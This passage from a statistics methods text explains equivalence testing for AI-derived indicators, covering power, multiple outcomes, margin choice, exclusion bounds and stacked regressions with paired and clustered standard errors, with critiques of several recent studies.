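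Skipping the power calculation can waste an experiment. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two training runs for each method. Each run's score measured how well the model separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The methods differed by less than 0.006, which was within the margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test failed (p = 0.33). In simulations with the variability seen in those runs, the design had about a 3 per cent chance of passing. It would have needed 12 runs per method for 80 per cent power, even if the methods were identical.

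The figure of 12 rests on a variance estimated from four runs. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate, the required number could be anywhere from 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai's experiments suggest running a pilot and then planning with an upper confidence limit for the variance, because using the pilot's own estimate too often leads to an undersized study.

Some equivalence tests are more powerful than TOST. With a standard error of 0.09 and a true difference of zero, TOST passes only about 2 per cent of the time, which is below the 5 per cent rate of false passes the researcher will accept. A test with this property is called biased. *An unbiased test for the bioequivalence problem* (Brown, Hwang and Munk, 1997) presents more powerful alternatives, which help mainly in imprecise studies. Once the margin is several standard errors wide, one of the two one-sided tests almost always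 rejects, so TOST behaves like a single one-sided test and there is little power to gain.

### Several outcomes at once

Studies of AI-derived indicators often compare several outcomes, such as poverty, tree cover and health, with a benchmark. How strict each test should be depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

To claim that the AI series agrees with the benchmark on every outcome, a researcher needs all the tests to pass, but she can run each one at the 5 per cent level. The reasoning is the same as for the two halves of TOST. If the series fails to agree on even one outcome, she can reach the false conclusion only if that outcome's test wrongly passes. Drug regulators use this rule when they require a generic to match the original on both total exposure and peak concentration in the blood. Requiring every test to pass lowers power. With five independent outcomes and 80 per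 cent power for each, all five pass only 33 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent requires a margin of about 3.7 standard errors for every outcome.

If a researcher would claim success on whichever outcomes pass, the chance of at least one false claim grows with the number of tests. With five independent outcomes, each tested at 5 per cent and each with a true difference equal to the margin, at least one passes up to 23 per cent of the time. Berger and Senn (2014) explain in the blog exchange *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* that when a single rejection is enough, each test must have an error rate below the overall one. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5 per cent by the number of outcomes. Five outcomes are then each tested at 1 per cent, which corresponds to a 98 per cent interval.

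Suppose the five equivalence tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.045. All are below 0.05, so the researcher can claim agreement on all five outcomes jointly. If the researcher instead made a separate claim about each outcome, Bonferroni's correction would lower the threshold to 0.01, and only the outcome with p = 0.004 would pass. The joint claim needs no correction even though it is stronger, but it fails if any one test fails. If a sixth outcome had been included and had a p-value of 0.06, the researcher could not have claimed agreement on any outcome using the joint test.

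Correcting for multiple tests normally makes findings harder to obtain, but it makes it easier to conclude that two measures agree if a researcher still treats a non-significant difference as agreement. Testing five outcomes at 1 per cent each instead of 5 per cent raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.58 standard errors, so larger differences count as agreement.

### From generic drugs to social science

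Hodges and Lehmann suggested in 1954 that researchers should test whether two averages differ by more than the smallest difference of practical interest. Their test still started from the assumption that the averages were similar. Drug statisticians reversed that assumption in the 1970s and 1980s, and Schuirmann's comparison of two one-sided tests (TOST) with the power approach helped make TOST the standard method. The US Food and Drug Administration now accepts a generic if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of average blood levels, calculated on a logarithmic scale, lies between 80 and 125 per cent.

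An early application similar to AI measurement also came from the drug industry. Manufacturers measure the active ingredient in their tablets, at first by hand and later with automated equipment that extracts the drug slightly differently. Lung, Gorko and colleagues (2003), of AstraZeneca, argued in *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures* that ordinary tests of zero difference are a poor way to show that the automated method matches the manual one, and discussed TOST as a more rigorous alternative.

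Forest scientists applied equivalence testing to growth models, which predict how trees will develop. Researchers had validated these models by testing for a difference between predictions and field measurements. Robinson and Froese (2004) objected in *Model validation using equivalence tests* that this approach makes low-powered tests more likely to validate a model. They made the null hypothesis that the model is unacceptable, and tried the method on a forest growth model with a large database of measurements. *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* extended the check from averages to individual predictions, since a model can get the mean right and still be wrong about most of the trees.

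Measurement researchers call the trusted method the criterion and the cheaper one the surrogate. Here, the benchmark is the criterion and the AI-derived indicator is the surrogate. *Measurement agreement in percent body fat estimates among laboratory and field assessments* compared surrogate estimates of students' body fat with an X-ray scan. The researchers tested whether the group averages agreed, following a procedure that Dixon and others described in 2018. They took non-equivalence as the null hypothesis, set a margin of ±10 per cent and checked whether the 90 per cent interval fell inside it. A study of an AI-derived indicator can use the same arithmetic with θ in place of the difference in averages.

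Political scientists met the problem when testing theories that predict no effect. Rainey (2014), in *Arguing for a Negligible Effect*, argued that a non-significant coefficient is weak evidence for such a theory, and showed how to use 90 per cent intervals to argue against meaningful effects. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018) applied equivalence tests to the checks that support a causal claim, such as whether two groups were alike before one of them received a policy. Psychologists took up the method around the same time, helped by the primer and software in Lakens (2017), *Equivalence Tests*. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, presented TOST as a practical method for scientists across fields.

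### One-sided and Bayesian alternatives

When only one direction matters, a researcher can use a non-inferiority test, which is one of the two one-sided tests in TOST. In the example with an estimate of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.08, the lower test is significant (p = 0.006) although the equivalence test fails. If the benchmark effect is positive, the researcher could conclude that the AI series does not understate it by 0.15 SD or more, but the series might still overstate it. A non-inferiority test also needs a smaller sample. In the textbook chapter's calculation, a margin of 0.5 SD and 90 per cent power require 70 people per group for a one-sided test and 88 for TOST.

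Bayesian researchers use a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), which plays the same role as the margins. They combine the data with a prior distribution, which describes what they believed about θ before seeing the data, to obtain a posterior distribution. They conclude equivalence if the narrowest range that holds a set share of the posterior probability, often 95 per cent, lies inside the ROPE. With a flat prior and a 90 per cent range, this gives the same result as TOST.

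The Bayesian version also gives a direct probability that the difference is negligible. With a flat prior and the margin of 0.15, that probability is 99 per cent in the example with the standard error of 0.04 and 89 per cent in the one with 0.08, where TOST fails. An informative prior can help when data are scarce, but the rate of false passes is no longer fixed at 5 per cent, and researchers have to work it out by simulation. There is also no natural value for the share of probability to require, and according to the textbook chapter, common choices such as 89 or 95 per cent have no solid justification.

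In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, Lindley (1998) argued that the decision to approve a generic drug should depend on the losses from each kind of mistake as well as on the evidence. He showed for a simple trial that this approach can give seriously different results from significance tests. The same argument could apply to replacing a survey with an AI series, where the harm from a wrong effect estimate has to be weighed against the cost of another survey. In a test with a fixed 5 per cent error rate, these losses affect the result only through the choice of margin.

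## Choosing the equivalence margin

An equivalence test can show only that the difference in effects is smaller than Δ, so the choice of Δ determines what a claim of agreement means. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares eight language models' answers to survey questions from an affordable housing experiment with real people's answers. It tests whether the models reproduced a contrast between homeowners and renters in how the proximity of the housing affected their support. With a margin of ±0.20 support points, fixed in advance, only Qwen 2.5 passed. The researchers then tried other margins on the same results. No model passed at ±0.10, only Qwen passed at ±0.15, and Phi-4 also passed at ±0.25.

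A finding of equivalence means little if the margin is very wide, but a study has little chance of passing if the margin is very narrow, since 80 per cent power requires a margin of about 2.93 standard errors. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) recommends basing the margin on the intended use and fixing it in advance, in the units of the quantity compared.

### The smallest difference that would change a decision

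Suppose the city will reopen its job centres only if closing them raised poverty by more than 5 percentage points, because a training programme of the same cost would cut poverty by 5 points. Earlier research estimates that closure raises poverty by about 8 points. If an AI series understated this effect by 3 points, the city would fund the training programme instead, so the margin is 3 points, or about 0.29 SD in the example city. An overstatement would not change the decision, so the city needs only the one-sided non-inferiority test.

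Passing the test rules out differences of Δ or more, so Δ can equal the smallest difference that matters. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when language models should hand work to software tools, used a margin of 5 percentage points to test whether manipulating the models' preferences changed the results. Five points was also the study's threshold for counting a difference as an effect of preference. Passing rejects an effect of exactly 5 points, though not one of 4.9, contrary to the paper's caution that a pass is still compatible with an effect at the threshold. The small sample of three runs per condition is a bigger weakness.

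Many AI-derived indicators have no natural unit, so it helps to express the margin on a familiar scale. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of language models on German law problems, compared solutions people wrote with a model's help to those of the leading proprietary models. Its margin of ±5 raw points corresponds to about 0.9 grade points on the 18-point scale of German legal education, so a law teacher can judge whether a difference of that size matters.

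This method needs a known decision with a known threshold, and much research has neither. It also works poorly when the expected effect is close to the threshold. If earlier research had estimated the effect of closure at 5.5 points, the margin would be 0.5 points, and the study would need a standard error of about 0.2 points.

People with different interests may also want different margins. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) describes a trial that compared a cheap eye drug with an expensive one. Even before the results came out, some critics thought the trial's margin of five letters on an eye chart was too generous. Many doctors were already prescribing the cheap drug because it cost less.

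### A share of the benchmark effect

When there is no decision on which to base the margin, a researcher can require the AI effect to be close to the benchmark effect in relative terms. The rule for generic drugs, the obvious precedent, requires the ratio of average blood levels to lie between 80 and 125 per cent. Because 1/0.8 is 1.25, the result is the same whichever product is the numerator. In the job-centre example, where the benchmark effect is 8 points, the rule would accept an AI effect between 6.4 and 10 points.

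Bioequivalence tests use the ratio of two drugs' blood levels, which are always well above zero, but the effect of a policy may be close to zero. If the benchmark effect is 2 points, a range of 80 to 125 per cent accepts only estimates between 1.6 and 2.5 points, and if it is zero, the ratio is undefined. The benchmark effect is also only an estimate, so if a researcher sets Δ to 20 per cent of it, sampling error affects the margin.

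She can avoid the second problem by testing the two limits directly. If the true benchmark effect is positive, the AI effect is above 80 per cent of it when δ_AI − 0.8 δ_bench is positive, and below 125 per cent when δ_AI − 1.25 δ_bench is negative. Each condition needs a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. For a limit c, the standard error is

√(s_AI² + c² s_bench² − 2cρ s_AI s_bench),

where ρ is the correlation between the two estimated effects.

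Suppose both effects have a standard error of 1 point and ρ is 0.9. With a benchmark effect of 8 and an AI effect of 7.5, the test statistics are 2.46 and −4.47, so both tests reject and the AI series passes. With effects of 2 and 1.9, the statistics are 0.67 and −1.07, and the AI series fails, even though the estimates are 0.1 points apart instead of 0.5. A relative margin therefore suits effects that earlier studies have shown to be clearly different from zero. For other effects, researchers need a margin in absolute units.

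### Conventional values

The most common absolute margin is 0.2 SD, which Jacob Cohen's conventions class as a small effect. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) used this margin to compare exam questions written by language models with official SAT maths questions. Two language models graded all the questions on 24 criteria, and a criterion passed only if every pair of question sets differed by less than 0.2 SD. Between 9 and 12 criteria passed, depending on which model graded the questions and whether the analysis matched them.

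An chose a margin of ±0.2 SD because smaller differences are conventionally considered trivial, ±0.1 would need impractically large samples, and ±0.3 would be too lenient. A shortage of data may be a reason to postpone a study, but it does not make a difference of 0.15 SD negligible. The sample here was also large enough for a margin of ±0.1 SD. With 986 matched questions, the standard error is about 0.032 SD, so a comparison with no true difference would pass at that margin about 86 per cent of the time.

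A margin in standard deviations also changes with the spread of the data. The official questions' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.27 points under one judge and 0.49 under the other, so 0.2 SD is 0.05 points under the first and 0.10 under the second. In the example city, 0.2 SD is 2.1 percentage points of poverty, but it would be 1 point in a more uniform city with a standard deviation of 5 points. A fixed margin may exceed the benchmark effect, and an AI series that shows no effect could then pass.

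Researchers can also choose the convention that suits them. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of a small audio model with those of a GPT-4o mini baseline on a five-point scale. The paper calls its margin of ±0.25 points conservative because half a standard deviation, another common rule of thumb, would be 0.44. The 90 per cent interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the model passed the equivalence test, but it would have failed with a margin of 0.2 SD, or about 0.18 points.

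Some studies give no reason for their margin. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, tested whether a planning stage changed the success rate of AI coding agents by less than 10 percentage points. Their protocol records the margin, but their archive contains no justification for it based on deployment costs or statistical power. The standard error was between 5 and 6 points, so the margin was less than two standard errors wide, and the test would rarely have shown equivalence even if there were no true difference. The estimate was −10 points, at the edge of the margin, and the p-value was 0.50.

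In *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, Yang (2026) recommends margins of 0.01 for answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and 0.05 for standardised effects, again without giving a reason. Margins this narrow require large samples. In Yang's hypothetical survey, with 100 human answers and 123 model answers per condition, the model passes at ±0.02 with p below 0.01. But Yang's formula gives a standard error of 0.039, so even an estimated difference of zero would give a p-value of 0.31. The study would need about 3,700 answers of each kind per condition for 80 per cent power at that margin.

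An advantage of conventional margins is that researchers cannot adjust them to fit a result. For this reason, Campbell and Gustafson suggest that psychology journals adopt default margins in standardised units, though they accept that defaults will not suit every study. For an AI-derived indicator, a default of 0.2 SD is most useful when the researcher also converts it into the benchmark's units and compares it with effects reported in earlier work.

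### The benchmark's own variation

If two releases of a survey give effect estimates that differ by 0.1 SD, it seems unreasonable to demand closer agreement from an AI series. A researcher could therefore run the same regression on several releases and use the typical difference as the margin. This avoids having to decide which differences matter, but it requires comparable releases. The American Community Survey pools five years of answers for small areas, so consecutive releases share four years of data and their differences understate the sampling error. Releases five years apart share no answers, but poverty may have changed between them.

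A single pair of releases is also a poor guide to the margin. Suppose each release gives an effect with a standard error of 0.10 SD, the samples are independent and the true effect has not changed. The two estimates will differ by less than 0.02 SD in about 10% of pairs and by more than 0.23 SD in another 10%. A margin set from the observed difference could therefore be more than ten times larger for one pair than for an equally good one.

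If the margin is based on variation between releases, a less precise benchmark produces a wider margin. If the survey questioned half as many households, the difference between releases would be about 1.4 times as large on average, and the AI series could depart further from the benchmark and still pass. A researcher can use variation between releases to judge what precision she can reasonably expect, but not how large a difference is harmless.

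### A margin from disagreement between people

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to text and rating tasks, with human annotators as the benchmark. The study tested whether a language model could replace one member of a group of annotators without changing how well the group agreed. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

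The researchers split the annotators into two groups that had labelled the same 100 items. They computed α for the first group, then replaced its members one at a time with GPT-4o mini and computed α again. To estimate the uncertainty they used the bootstrap, which means that they drew random samples of 40 items, with replacement, and repeated the calculation on each. The margin was

Δ = (α_a − α_b) × fraction,

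where α_a and α_b are the agreement scores of the two human groups, and the fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, sets how strict the test is. As a control, they also replaced people with random labels. They repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results, shown here for 300 bootstrap draws.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Task | rate films from 1 to 5 | judge statements as true or false on three levels |
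| Annotators per group | 19 | 43 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| α with humans only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| α with the language model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| α with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| p-value, language model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The language model passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. He and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the difficulty of fact-checking, and write that substituting the model lowers agreement there. But average agreement rose from 0.098 to 0.100, a change much smaller than the margin of 0.034.

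The unstable margin probably explains the failure better. Its standard deviation across the ten runs was 0.030, almost as large as its mean, so it was probably close to zero in some runs. The formula does not take the absolute value of α_a − α_b, so the margin could also be negative, in which case no model could pass. Two runs with p-values near 0.8 would lift the average to about 0.16, even if the other eight passed easily.

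On PolitiFact, random labels lowered agreement by only 0.008, less than a quarter of the margin, so a precise test would accept them as a substitute for a human. He and colleagues show that the effect of replacing one annotator is inversely proportional to the size of the group, so with 43 annotators almost any replacement barely changes the group's α. The margin, by contrast, comes from comparing two entirely different groups of people. A fairer margin would be based on how much α changes when one person at a time moves from the second group into the first.

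The p-values are invalid as well. The formula for the test statistics divides by

s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the α scores from the bootstrap, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scores. The sample size is therefore the number of bootstrap draws, which the researcher can raise at will by running the computer for longer. On MovieLens, He and colleagues tried between 50 and 500 draws and found that p-values tended to fall as the number rose. They interpreted this as growing stability, but the formula would produce the same pattern with no new information.

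Suppose the observed difference is 0.020, the margin is 0.025, and both the α scores and the difference between them have a standard deviation of 0.03 across draws. With equal numbers of scores in the two sets, the formula gives a p-value of 0.20 for 50 draws, 0.02 for 300 and 0.004 for 500. The correct p-value is 0.43 for any number of draws. The standard deviation of the difference across bootstrap draws is already its standard error, because it estimates how much the result would vary with other items. Dividing by the square root of the number of draws gives only the precision of the average bootstrap score. With enough draws, any estimate inside the margin therefore passes the test, however few items people have labelled.

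The model might still pass a correct test on MovieLens, since agreement is 0.199 either way, but the p-value of 0.004 is not evidence that it would. A researcher could fix the test by computing the difference in α within each draw and checking whether the middle 90 per cent of these differences lies inside the margin.

### Margins chosen after seeing the data

The annotation study uses the first group's labels to calculate both the margin and the difference tested against it. Campbell and Gustafson examine margins that depend on the data. In their extreme case, a researcher obtains a 90 per cent interval from −0.2 to 0.5 and then sets the margin at 0.51. Every study passes this way, whatever the true difference, so the test no longer limits false passes to 5 per cent. In their simulations, the more closely the margin followed the data, the more often the test passed falsely.

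They conclude that the margin must be independent of the data, and that fixing it in advance guarantees this, although a margin set afterwards can also be independent. In one trial of an inhaled insulin, the company had tried and failed to show that the product was better than another treatment, and had set no margin for non-inferiority. The US regulator applied its standard margin for insulins, 0.4 on a measure of long-term blood sugar. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.3, so the regulator accepted that the product was not materially worse.

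A margin fixed in advance can still be too wide. Two large trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met their margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and clots, but advisers to the US regulator judged that margin too generous. They were also concerned about liver damage, and the regulator refused to approve the drug. Campbell and Gustafson recommend asking an independent party to set the margin, because researchers who hope to publish a finding of equivalence benefit from a wide one. For an AI-derived indicator, the agency that runs the benchmark survey or a journal editor could do this before the analysis.

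European drug regulators allow a company to claim closer agreement than it planned to show, but not to widen its planned limits. If the planned limits are 0.80 and 1.25 and the confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15, the company may claim equivalence within the narrower range. Campbell and Gustafson point out that this could encourage researchers to register the widest margin that would be accepted and tighten it later.

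### Reporting the smallest passing margin

The margin in the extreme case is still useful as a description of the data. For a symmetric interval, the smallest passing margin is

Δ_min = |θ̂| + 1.645 SE,

which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90 per cent interval. The test passes at any larger margin and fails at any smaller one. With an estimate of 0.05 SD, it is 0.12 when the standard error is 0.04 and 0.18 when it is 0.08.

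Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show how to report the smallest margin at which an equivalence test passes. They studied how scores for research proposals change when a newer language model replaces an older one as the judge. Giving both versions the same facts changed the gap between their scores by 0.060 SD, and the smallest passing margin was 0.143. Because this margin came from the data, they do not claim equivalence. They call the margin an exclusion bound, meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large. They treat results with very wide bounds, such as 0.427, as inconclusive.

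Researchers can legitimately report Δ_min as an exclusion bound, even though they cannot legitimately use it as the margin for an equivalence test. The 90 per cent interval, extended to include zero, covers the true difference at least 95 per cent of the time, so the statement that the difference is smaller than Δ_min is correct at least that often. Researchers cannot conclude from this that the difference is negligible, because the bound does not depend on what matters in practice.

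Readers who disagree about Δ can compare their own margin with the bound. The table applies the calculation to results from this section.

| Comparison | 90% interval | Margin used | Smallest passing margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urban Publics*, Qwen 2.5 (support points) | −0.058 to 0.139 | 0.20 | 0.139 |
| *Urban Publics*, Phi-4 (support points) | 0.041 to 0.232 | 0.20 | 0.232 |
| *Conversational Audio Equalization* (rating points) | 0.002 to 0.229 | 0.25 | 0.229 |
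| *BenGER* (raw points) | −3.4 to 3.3 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues (percentage points) | about −19 to −1 | 10 | about 19 |

Reporting the bound lets readers apply their own margin without rerunning the analysis or trusting the original choice. In the legal benchmark, the result passes with a margin of 4 raw points but not with a margin of 3. Researchers who report the bound also gain less from picking a generous margin, because readers can see how much of that margin was necessary to pass.

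Researchers should report the bound with the estimate and its standard error, because the same bound can come from a large, precisely measured difference or a small, noisy one. An estimate of 0.10 SD with a standard error of 0.024 gives a bound of 0.14 SD, and so does an estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.085. A larger sample would lower the bound substantially only in the second case. The statistician Tie-Hua Ng warned that a second study of the same size will confirm a margin set at the first study's bound only about half the time, because its own bound is as likely to be higher as lower.

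## Estimating the difference with a stacked regression

An equivalence test needs an estimate of θ and its standard error. A researcher can get both from one regression on data in which every neighbourhood appears twice, once with its benchmark value and once with its AI-derived value. The regression is easy to run, but it is also easy to get the wrong standard error or add control variables that have no influence on θ.

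### The data set and the equation

In another made-up city, three of six neighbourhoods lost their job centres. Economists would call these three treated and the other three untreated.

| Neighbourhood | Group | Benchmark poverty (%) | AI-derived poverty (%) | Gap (AI minus benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | treated | 30 | 27 | −3 |
| 2 | treated | 34 | 30 | −4 |
| 3 | treated | 38 | 33 | −5 |
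| 4 | untreated | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| 5 | untreated | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | untreated | 22 | 21 | −1 |

Stacking the two poverty columns on top of each other gives 12 rows. Each row needs two indicators: T is 1 if the neighbourhood lost its job centre, and A is 1 if the value came from the AI model. The rows for neighbourhoods 1 and 4 look like this:

| Neighbourhood | Poverty (%) | T | A | T × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
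| 1 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The regression is

Y = α + δT + ηA + θ(T × A) + error,

where Y is poverty. Each coefficient is a mean or a difference between means:

- α is the benchmark mean in untreated neighbourhoods, here 20.
- δ is the effect under the benchmark, 34 − 20 = 14 points.
- η is how much higher the AI model rates untreated neighbourhoods than the benchmark does. Both means are 20, so η is 0.
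- θ is the coefficient of the interaction term. The effect under the AI approach is δ + θ, which is 30 − 20 = 10 points, so θ is −4.

If the explanatory variable is continuous, such as the distance to the nearest job centre, δ is the slope under the benchmark and θ is the difference between the two slopes. In a study with several automated methods, each method needs its own set of rows, indicator and interaction term, as in the equation Howell and colleagues used in Phoenix.

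### θ as an effect on the gap

There is a shorter route to the same number. If a researcher subtracts each neighbourhood's benchmark row from its AI row, α and δT cancel because they appear in both. What remains is

gap = η + θT + error.

θ is therefore the effect of the explanatory variable on the gap between the two series. In the example, the mean gap is −4 in treated neighbourhoods and 0 in the others, so θ is again −4. The two results match exactly because a least-squares coefficient is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and the weights depend only on the explanatory variables. Subtracting one series' coefficient from the other's thus gives the same result as regressing the gap on those variables.

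The stacked regression has the same form as a difference-in-differences study, which compares how an outcome changed over time in treated and untreated places. In a difference-in-differences study, A marks the later period instead of the AI approach. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (Rodrigues and Hatfield, 2026) shows that analysts can work with either the effect on the later outcome or the effect on the change. Much of what economists have learned about these studies therefore applies to comparisons of measurement approaches.

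A constant error leaves θ at zero. If the average error differs between the groups, θ is not zero, and adding the same correction to every value does not change it. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, considers experiments in which a model scores the outcome, such as the quality of an essay, and the researcher corrects every score by one average error. The estimated treatment effect is still biased by the difference between the two groups' mean errors, however many essays people mark by hand. In the six neighbourhoods, the AI values are 2 points too low on average. Adding 2 to all of them corrects the city's mean but leaves the estimated effect at 10 points instead of 14.

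The stacked regression and the gap regression agree only if every neighbourhood has both values. Suppose there are no usable photographs of neighbourhood 3. The stacked regression would then compare a benchmark effect from six neighbourhoods with an AI effect from five, and θ would be 8.5 − 14 = −5.5. The gap regression can use only the five complete pairs and gives −3.5. The stacked estimate mixes the model's errors with the effect of omitting the poorest neighbourhood from one series. Researchers should therefore drop units that are missing either value before stacking.

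### Standard errors for paired series

The variance of the estimated difference is the sum of the two effects' variances minus twice their covariance. In the example this is 3.33 + 6.67 − 2 × 4.67 = 0.67, so the standard error is 0.82. Leaving out the covariance gives a variance of 10 and a standard error of 3.16. Regression software run on the stacked data with default settings also gives 3.16, because it treats the 12 rows as 12 separate neighbourhoods.

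| | Paired | Wrongly treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of θ | −4 | −4 |
| Standard error | 0.82 | 3.16 |
| Test statistic | −4.90 | −1.26 |
| Degrees of freedom | 4 | 8 |
| p-value, test of no difference | 0.008 | 0.24 |

A researcher who ignores the pairing would find no significant difference. If they also took this as evidence of agreement, they would report that the AI series reproduces the benchmark effect, although it understates that effect by more than a quarter.

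Pairing helps because the two series rise and fall together. Benchmark poverty in the treated neighbourhoods runs from 30 to 38, but the AI values follow it closely, so the gap varies only from −3 to −5. If the AI values were unrelated to the benchmark within each group, the covariance would be about zero and pairing would not reduce the variance of the difference. Some designs have no pairs, such as Yang's hypothetical survey, where the model's answers do not belong to particular respondents and the two variances therefore add.

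Researchers who prefer the stacked form can cluster the standard errors by neighbourhood. Cluster-robust standard errors allow any correlation among rows in the same cluster and assume that different clusters are independent (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022, *Cluster-Robust Inference*). In a two-period design, clustering by unit gives the same standard error as a regression on the differences, apart from a small-sample correction, according to *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025). In the example, the usual correction for clustered data gives a standard error of 0.86 instead of 0.82.

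Sometimes the clusters should be larger than a single neighbourhood. If the cars that take street photographs cover a whole district on one day, the weather and the season affect every image there, and the model's errors may be similar across the district. With M neighbourhoods in every district and a correlation of ρ between their contributions to the estimate, the true variance is 1 + (M − 1)ρ times the variance calculated without the correlation. For 20 neighbourhoods and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, so the standard error should be 1.7 times as large as the one calculated without the correlation.

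Ignoring the pairing usually makes the standard error too large, so a good AI measure may fail the equivalence test. Ignoring correlation within a district makes the standard error too small, so a poor measure may pass.

### Seemingly unrelated regression

Another method is to fit one regression per approach and then estimate how the two sets of coefficients vary together. Economists call this seemingly unrelated regression because the equations look separate but their errors are correlated. When both equations contain the same predictors, the coefficients are identical to those from ordinary least squares, as UCLA's *fitting a seemingly unrelated regression sureg manually* notes, and the method adds only the covariance between the equations.

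The statistical program Stata has a command for this, *suest*. According to its manual page, it combines stored regressions, including ones fitted to overlapping samples, and can cluster the result. Stata's *Using gsem to combine estimation results* (2014) refers to the *suest* covariance estimate as the robust variance from a "stacked model", so the method is a stacked regression under another name. The command also accepts models of different kinds, such as a linear regression for a poverty rate and a probit for a yes-or-no label, but their coefficients are not on a common scale, so the difference between them would mean little.

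The manual also shows why to avoid the shortcut in the classic Hausman test, which checks whether two estimators agree. The shortcut takes the variance of their difference to be one variance minus the other, which is valid only if one of the estimators is as precise as possible under the hypothesis of no difference. In the manual's example on health insurance, the shortcut gives a chi-squared statistic of −0.18, but a valid chi-squared statistic cannot be negative. In the six neighbourhoods, it would give a variance of 3.33 or −3.33, depending on the order of subtraction, when the correct value is 0.67.

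### Resampling whole neighbourhoods

The bootstrap can estimate the standard error without a formula. For a city of 400 neighbourhoods, the researcher draws 400 at random with replacement, keeps both rows of each one, and refits the regression. After many repetitions, the standard deviation of the θ values estimates the standard error, and the middle 90 per cent of them form an interval that she can compare with the margin. If she drew single rows instead of neighbourhoods, she would break up the pairs and get a standard error close to the unpaired one.

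This procedure is called the pairs cluster bootstrap. Every resample has the same size here because every neighbourhood has two rows, but the number of treated neighbourhoods varies. With three treated and three untreated neighbourhoods, on average one resample in 32 contains only one group, and θ cannot be calculated. MacKinnon and colleagues advise against the pairs cluster bootstrap for linear regression because, in simulations, tests based on it can reject the null hypothesis far too often or far too rarely.

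They recommend the restricted wild cluster bootstrap, which leaves the explanatory variables as they are and changes only the errors. For an equivalence test it would work as follows:

1. Fit the stacked regression with θ fixed at the edge of the margin, for example at Δ, and keep the residuals.
2. For each neighbourhood, toss a coin. On heads, reverse the signs of both of its residuals, and on tails leave them alone.
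3. Add these residuals to the fitted values to create new outcomes, then fit the regression and calculate the test statistic for θ = Δ.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics that lie further below zero than the real one.

The researcher then does the same with θ fixed at −Δ, counting simulated statistics further above zero than the observed one. Both p-values must be below 0.05 to conclude equivalence. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest 9,999 draws or more if computing time allows. More draws make the p-values more stable but cannot make up for too few neighbourhoods.

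### Few treated units

Even in a study of a thousand neighbourhoods, standard errors can be unreliable if the policy affected only a handful of them. Alvarez and colleagues simulated this case with 100 untreated units and no true effect, so a 5 per cent test should have rejected the null hypothesis 5 per cent of the time.

| Treated units | True variance divided by average estimated variance | Share of tests that wrongly rejected |
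|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 35% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 22% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 16% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 15% |

The usual robust formula estimates the spread among treated units from those units alone. A single treated unit lies exactly on its group's mean, so its residual is zero and the formula treats it as having no random variation. With two or three treated units, the residuals are still too small on average, and the estimated variance is very uncertain. Adding untreated units does not solve this, since the problem depends on the number of treated units, not their share. Stacking does not solve it either, because the clustered standard error in the stacked regression is essentially the robust one from the gap regression, where each neighbourhood counts once.

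In an equivalence test, this leads to false agreement. In the simulated setting with five treated units, a one-sided 5 per cent test would wrongly reject about 11 per cent of the time, so TOST could pass an AI series whose true difference equals the margin about twice as often as it should. Stata's default correction hardly helps because it uses all 105 clusters to choose the critical value. The bootstrap that resamples whole units has a similar problem. If only one neighbourhood is treated, about 37 per cent of the draws leave it out, and all the others give the treated group the same mean gap.

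One remedy is to assume that the gap varies equally in treated and untreated units, so that the untreated units can help estimate the variation in the treated ones. In the simulation, this gave approximately correct error rates even with one treated unit. However, the assumption is questionable for AI measures, whose errors may well vary more in places the policy affected. MacKinnon and colleagues found that a more cautious variance estimate, based on leaving out one cluster at a time, over-rejects considerably less but still fails when very few clusters are treated. For some cases where even the wild cluster bootstrap fails, they discuss randomisation inference, which compares the estimate with those obtained by reassigning the treatment at random.

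### Controls that cancel

Most studies control for other characteristics of the neighbourhoods, such as the age of the housing, and many include fixed effects, which are separate intercepts for each zip code or district. A natural way to do this is to add the controls to the stacked regression:

Y = α + δT + ηA + θ(T × A) + γX + error,

where X is the control. But this does not change θ at all. Whatever controls the researcher adds in this form, the estimate is exactly the unadjusted difference.

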